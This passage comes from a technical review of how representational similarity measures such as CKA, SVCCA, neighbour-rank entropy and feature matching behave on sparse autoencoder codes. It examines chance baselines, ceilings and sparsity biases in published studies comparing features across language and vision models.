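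The RV coefficient is the same as linear CKA, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.45 comes from the choice of models. This makes it risky to compare Procrustes with the measures that cover all 204 pairs. Linear and unbiased CKA also differ surprisingly widely after calibration, given that calibrated linear CKA closely matched unbiased CKA in simulations.

A stable correlation does not prove that a measure is accurate. If capable models do not converge, the measures whose trend vanished are the right ones. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. They also found statistically significant similarity in all 204 pairs with both local and global measures, so the disagreement is about the size and trend of that similarity.

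The trend persists under CKNNA, even though CKNNA uses the sizes of similarities, which again suggests that locality matters more than ranking. But CKNNA also uses rank to select neighbours, so it doesn't fully separate locality from ranking. If all neighbours in a list were equally similar, CKNNA would equal neighbour overlap, apart from a small effect of centring. A Spearman RSA on the same models would be more informative, but Gröger and colleagues used one only in their simulations.

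Gröger and colleagues conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They base this on a version of CKA that converts a distance d into the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), so a small σ restricts the comparison to close pairs. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1, but most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance. Significant similarity appeared at σ = 0.5 and above.

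The result at σ = 0.1 is weak evidence about local distances. At that setting, two inputs at a distance of 1 would have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. If most distances are that large, most entries off the table's diagonal are also practically zero, and the comparison can't show whether the models agree.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separately varied the scale of the relations it compared and how closely distances had to agree. It found that models converge in both local and global relations between inputs, and that convergence weakens when distances must agree more closely. This suggests that models share the ranking of distances, rather than only local neighbourhoods. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* describes the global measure as the overlap between minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all inputs using the smallest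 total length of links, and its choice of links depends only on the order of the distances.

But minimum spanning trees also depend heavily on local structure. If all distances differ, the tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Agreement between two trees may therefore be largely local.

Other tests of local measures also give mixed results. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) compares CKA with two cardinal variants restricted to near neighbours. kCKA keeps only the similarities between each input and its nearest neighbours. MKA also rescales these similarities so that they add up to the same total for every input. On a benchmark of six tests, MKA did best for vision models, with kCKA close behind, but ordinary CKA clearly did best for language models.

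The number of neighbours also mattered for these variants. When Islam and colleagues merged five concentric rings of points one at a time, kCKA tracked the change only with short neighbour lists, while MKA tracked it at every length they tried. Neither the benchmark nor Gröger and colleagues' comparison used sparse codes, so the evidence that local measures suit sparse codes comes mainly from calculations like those for the 8,000 rare features.

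### A measure based on the rank of the nearest neighbour

Umar and Laio use a rank-based measure that takes each input's single nearest neighbour in representation A, rather than a list of k neighbours, and finds that neighbour's rank in representation B. If A carries no information about B, the ranks are spread evenly from 1 to n − 1. If nearest neighbours in A are also close in B, the ranks are concentrated near 1.

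The measure, conditional copula entropy (CCE), captures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. One divides the possible ranks into M ≈ √n equal bins, finds the share p_b of inputs in each bin b, and computes

CCE(A → B) ≈ log M + Σ_b p_b log p_b

An even spread gives a CCE of 0, and the maximum, log M, is about 3.5 for 1,000 inputs. Under Umar and Laio's formula for one-dimensional Gaussian representations, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a CCE of only 0.43. The chance level does not depend on the number of features, but with 1,000 inputs it should be about 0.016 rather than 0, because a histogram of a finite sample is never perfectly even.

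Unlike CKA and neighbour overlap, CCE can give different values in the two directions, which could be useful for comparing SAEs of different sizes. If one dictionary contains all the features of another and many more, neighbours in the larger one may predict neighbours in the smaller one better than the reverse. A symmetric score would show only that the two dictionaries differ.

CCE has some of the same weaknesses as neighbour overlap on sparse codes. An input's nearest neighbour in A may share no features with it in B. That neighbour then ties with hundreds of other inputs in B, so its rank is arbitrary and the program should break the tie at random. Activation strength also often decides which input is nearest. With raw codes and Euclidean distance, the weakest code could be nearest to almost every input in both models, and CCE would then be high even if the models' features were unrelated.

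## How published studies have compared sparse features across models

Bangachev and colleagues seem to be almost alone in applying CKA and SVCCA directly to sparse codes. Other researchers have mostly compared dictionary vectors or matched each feature with a counterpart in another model, so CKA's faults on sparse codes affect fewer published results than one might expect. These other methods also have chance levels and blind spots, some of which come from sparsity.

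### CKA and SVCCA on the codes

Bangachev and colleagues repeated their comparison on COCO, a collection of captioned images, with 8,192 features instead of 16,384, and saw no difference. This is a weak check on ordinary CKA because, for evenly firing codes and 1,000 inputs, halving the width lowers the predicted chance level only from 0.94 to 0.89. Their separate test of matched features has a better baseline because it measures how many standard deviations a correlation lies above a randomised average.

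*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) also uses SAEs and CKA, but it uses CKA to compare the layers of two image encoders, apparently on their dense activations, so the objection to using CKA on non-negative codes does not apply.

### SVCCA on dictionary vectors

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs from different language models arrange their features in the same way. They proceeded as follows:

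1. Run both models on the same text and correlate every feature of one SAE with every feature of the other over the tokens.
2. Pair each feature with its most correlated counterpart.
3. Drop pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features chose the same partner.
4. Put the dictionary vectors of the remaining pairs into two tables, with one row per pair, and compute SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) between the tables.

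The tables in the last step contain signed dictionary vectors rather than codes, so the objection about non-negativity does not apply to these scores. Each row represents a feature rather than an input, so a high score means that features with similar vectors in one model have similar vectors in the other.

The pairing does use the codes. Non-negativity does little harm there, because it limits negative correlations and features are paired by their highest positive correlation. Rarity is more of a problem, because some features fire on only a few of the 22,500 to 30,000 tokens that Lan and colleagues used in their main comparisons. If one feature fires on a single token, and another fires equally strongly on that token and three others, their correlation is 0.5, though the overlap may be accidental. Accidental pairs should lower the later scores, however, because nothing makes their dictionary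 vectors correspond.

As a baseline, Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two Google language models, SVCCA was 0.70 with the real feature pairs and 0.009 with random ones. The corresponding RSA scores were 0.195 and 0.0004. Nearly all pairs of layers, apart from those involving a model's first layer, scored clearly higher with the real feature pairs than with random ones.

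They also compared groups of features related to one concept. The table shows the groups for two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The fifth column gives the average absolute correlation between two unrelated directions, which is calculated as √(2/(π(n − 1))) for n feature pairs and is not one of their results.

| Concept | Feature pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | Expected by chance for one direction | RSA |
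| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The random baselines almost exactly match what SVCCA would give if it kept one direction from each table. If it kept two, the baselines would be about 0.08 for Time and 0.21 for Countries. This suggests that the SVCCA scores measure agreement along only one main axis of the dictionary vectors.

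That would explain why SVCCA is so much higher than RSA, which uses the distances between all the features. It would also explain why one SVCCA score rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues removed the pairs with shared partners, since a few odd vectors can change which axis comes first. RSA scores may instead be too low, because many dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their distances are almost equal and the order of those distances is noisy.

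The scores also cover only a minority of features, because the filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in one comparison of two Llama models. Filtering can change the score substantially. Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs trained with different random seeds on a one-layer model, and SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they removed features that fire on full stops and padding. It stayed at 0.73 when they instead removed features for seven randomly chosen tokens.

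A further control used SAEs trained on a Pythia-70M with random weights. These had very little similarity to SAEs trained on the real model, which suggests that the method measures more than the statistics of the text. But only about 1% of pairs passed the filters in that comparison. Its SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 8 billion for the public ones, and with so little training, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed even between real models.

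### The best partner for each feature

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared the codes directly, one feature at a time, between Pythia-160M, a Transformer, and Mamba-130M, which instead carries a running state from token to token. They trained a 24,576-feature SAE on each layer of both models and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then took the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer.

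| Comparison | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and another Pythia trained with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia and a random SAE | Below 0.196 |

Even SAEs trained on the same activations average only 0.806 (third row), so the 0.681 in the first row is closer to full agreement than it looks.

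Wang and colleagues recognised that taking a maximum inflates the score and that sparsity can inflate it further, so they gave their random SAE as many features as the Mamba SAE and the same sparsity. Coincidence alone would not bring the score near 0.196 for most features. If unrelated features each fire on 0.1% of the million tokens, two of them fire together on one token on average. The best match among some 590,000 candidates would share eight or nine tokens, for a correlation below 0.01. The random SAE probably scores higher because its features still respond to particular words, which would make it a stricter baseline than shuffling the tokens.

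The measure avoids the main faults of CKA. Each Pythia feature counts once, however often it fires, and over a million tokens, features are unlikely to match by chance unless they are very rare. But many Pythia features can match the same Mamba feature, so the average does not show what share of the two dictionaries matches.

Sparsity still affects the scores. When Wang and colleagues doubled the sparsity penalty, the Pythia–Mamba average rose from 0.681 to 0.720, and the average between two sets of SAEs trained on the same model rose from 0.806 to 0.833. With top-k SAEs, the two averages were 0.643 and 0.726. Raw averages from SAEs with different settings are therefore not comparable, but each Pythia–Mamba average can be compared with its ceiling, the same-model average for the same settings.

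Correlations also depend on the kind of feature. Features that fire on a single word or punctuation mark often have a near-perfect partner in the other model, and more than a quarter of Pythia features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. Features for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features can fire on the same theme but most strongly on different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. Features below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture, because a low score may mean that the feature is complex, poor or truly different.

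### Matching whole sets of codes

Soft matching lets every feature take part without letting one popular feature serve as everyone's partner. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* applies it to neurons and to sparse codes. If r_ij is the correlation between feature i in one set and feature j in the other, the score is

max over P of Σ_ij P_ij r_ij

Each entry of P is the amount of a feature in one set that is matched with a feature in the other. The entries are non-negative, and each row sums to 1/N_a and each column to 1/N_b, where N_a and N_b are the numbers of features in the two sets. When N_a and N_b are equal, the best P is a one-to-one pairing.

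*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* argues that superposition lowers similarity scores for neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to one feature, and its best match in the other network mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent all three features. Separating the features should therefore raise the score.

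In the toy models described earlier, it did so except in the smallest networks, which had 8 neurons each and few features in common. The experiment on trained networks used 50,000 images and pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Replacing neurons with SAE features raised the soft-matching score at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, it raised the score at a deep layer and lowered it at an intermediate one. The score may have dropped there because the intermediate layer's neurons already correspond to fairly simple features, so the SAE adds errors and has little to separate.

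Linear regression, which predicts one set of units from weighted sums of the other, gave a less favourable result. SAE features generally predicted neurons better than neurons did. But predicting one SAE's features from another's worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the toy model with 32 neurons. The paper's explanation is that the reconstruction errors from the two SAEs add up. Rare features are also hard to predict because the regression has few examples to learn from.

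Soft matching centres and rescales every feature, so common features do not dominate. As with standardised CKA, the drawback is that a feature that fires on one image counts as much as one that fires on a thousand. To guard against chance, the toy-model experiments use an untrained SAE with the same architecture to measure how much of a gain comes from width and sparsity alone. The experiments also use a simpler measure, semi-matching, which chooses each feature's partner on one set of inputs and measures the correlation on another, so a coincidence in the first set does not raise the score. Semi-matching gave similar results to soft matching.

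### One-to-one matching of dictionary vectors

When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their dictionary vectors lie in the same space, so they can be compared directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) does this with a method from Paulo and Belrose. It computes the cosine similarity between every vector in one dictionary and every vector in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs the encoder vectors in the same way. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

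This comparison does not use the codes, so firing rates and the number of test inputs cannot bias the result. The threshold is also far above chance. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, a random vector's best match among 16,384 others has an absolute cosine of about 0.18.

Non-negativity does matter in one detail, Jedryszek and Crook's use of absolute cosines, which treats a vector and its opposite as a perfect match. Because activations cannot be negative, a feature that pushes the model towards formal language and one that pushes it away are different features. Keeping the sign would avoid this mistake, which may be rare in practice.

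Ordinary top-k SAEs trained with three different seeds shared fewer than 2% of their features. With a penalty on large weights, they shared about 35% of the features that survived training. The number of shared features grew less than these percentages suggest, because the penalty also killed most features. With 40 active features per input, 1,699 features survived, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. By these figures, the number of shared features would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same features.

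*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the same criterion to test how the amount of training data affects matching. It compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of top-k that fixes the average number of active features per input across a batch.

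| SAE | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Shared, both cosines above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that two SAEs have the same features.

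Agreement on the partner is weak evidence of a shared feature. In one example pair, the partner of a feature for medical words was a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Some of the agreement may come from the SAEs' starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, and one of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Feature numbers are arbitrary unless the SAEs start from the same random weights, so these SAEs probably did. SAEs with different starting weights might agree less, so comparing the 28.9% with results for different seeds is risky.

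### Same direction, different inputs

Matching features by their dictionary vectors may pair them differently than matching them by their activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two similarities can disagree completely, even between SAEs that reconstruct everything perfectly. Two features can write to the same direction but never fire on the same input, as when an SAE splits one feature into two, or they can always fire together but write to perpendicular directions.

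How often this happens in practice is a separate question. In the one-layer model that Lan and colleagues used to compare different seeds, pairing features by cosine similarity gave an SVCCA score of 0.92, and pairing them by activations gave 0.94.

Splitting also limits how high correlations can be. If one SAE has a single feature and the other divides its activations evenly between two, the single feature's similarity to each of the two is √(1/2), or 0.71. If the activations are divided evenly among ten, it is 0.32. So some of the middling scores between Pythia and Mamba could come from features that both models share but the SAEs split differently.

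To handle splits, Suvorikova and colleagues let a feature distribute its weight over several partners. For features with activations h_j and h_k, they define the similarity

ρ_jk = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where E is the average over inputs, and the cost of matching the two as 2(1 − ρ_jk). They then look for the cheapest way of assigning all the weight in one dictionary to the other, with a small penalty that spreads the assignments out. Each feature's weight is its average squared activation. Soft matching is the special case in which all the features of a dictionary have equal weight.

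This similarity is uncentred, so the shared-orthant argument does apply to it. Two unrelated on-off features that each fire with probability p have a similarity of p instead of 0. This is negligible when p is 0.1%. But in the smallest experiment, 16 of each SAE's 64 features were active at a time, so the average firing rate was 25%. Unrelated features would score about 0.25 if they fired equally often and with constant strength. Changes in firing rates between topics could therefore change the matching cost even if the features corresponded equally well. Subtracting the means would remove this offset.

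Weighting by squared activation favours common features, though less than CKA does. A feature that fires on 10% of inputs gets 100 times the weight of one that fires equally strongly on 0.1%, compared with about 8,100 times in CKA. The choice of weights can determine the result. SAEs trained with different seeds on the same small model agreed less on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors with squared-activation weights but only 1.5 with equal weights.

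In larger models, the strongest features held about half of the total weight but accounted for 16% to 29% of the matching cost. The weakest held about a tenth of the weight but accounted for 28% to 40%. Strong features therefore seem more reproducible across seeds. If so, a measure such as CKA, which gives more weight to common and strong features, would probably make two SAEs look more alike than a count of shared features would.

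### Same features or same similarities?

Matching tests whether two SAEs have the same features. CKA and neighbour overlap test whether two sets of codes relate the inputs to one another in the same way. Two SAEs can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Suppose one SAE has a feature that fires with strength √2, and another has two features that fire on exactly the same inputs with strength 1. The single feature and the pair each add 2 to the inner product of any two inputs on which they fire. If the second SAE replaces every feature of the first with such a pair, the two Gram matrices are identical, so CKA and neighbour overlap cannot distinguish the codes (apart from ties). A one-to-one matching, however, leaves half of the second SAE's features without a partner. In the earlier example, two SAEs shared 8,000 rare features but each had a different frequent feature. Matching would pair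 nearly all of their features, but unbiased CKA was 0.50.

Splitting lowers both kinds of score. If the second SAE divides every feature evenly into two that never fire together, the best correlation for each original feature is about 0.71, and for rare, independent features unbiased CKA is also about 0.71. Splitting can be identified from the table of correlations, where each original feature has two equally good partners, but not from either score alone.

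Matching individual features gives more direct evidence than whole-set measures that two models have learned the same concepts, and it shows which features agree. However, researchers must decide what counts as a match, and a feature may lack one because the other SAE failed to learn it, even though the other model has it. Whole-set measures suit questions about similarity between inputs, such as whether two models group the same pictures together. Researchers can often answer those questions by comparing the dense activations, without using SAEs.

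Both approaches need a ceiling as well as a chance level. Wang and colleagues' score of 0.806 for two sets of SAEs on the same model serves as a ceiling. For CKA on sparse codes, the equivalent would be the score between two SAEs trained with different seeds on one model's activations, computed on the same inputs as the comparison between models.
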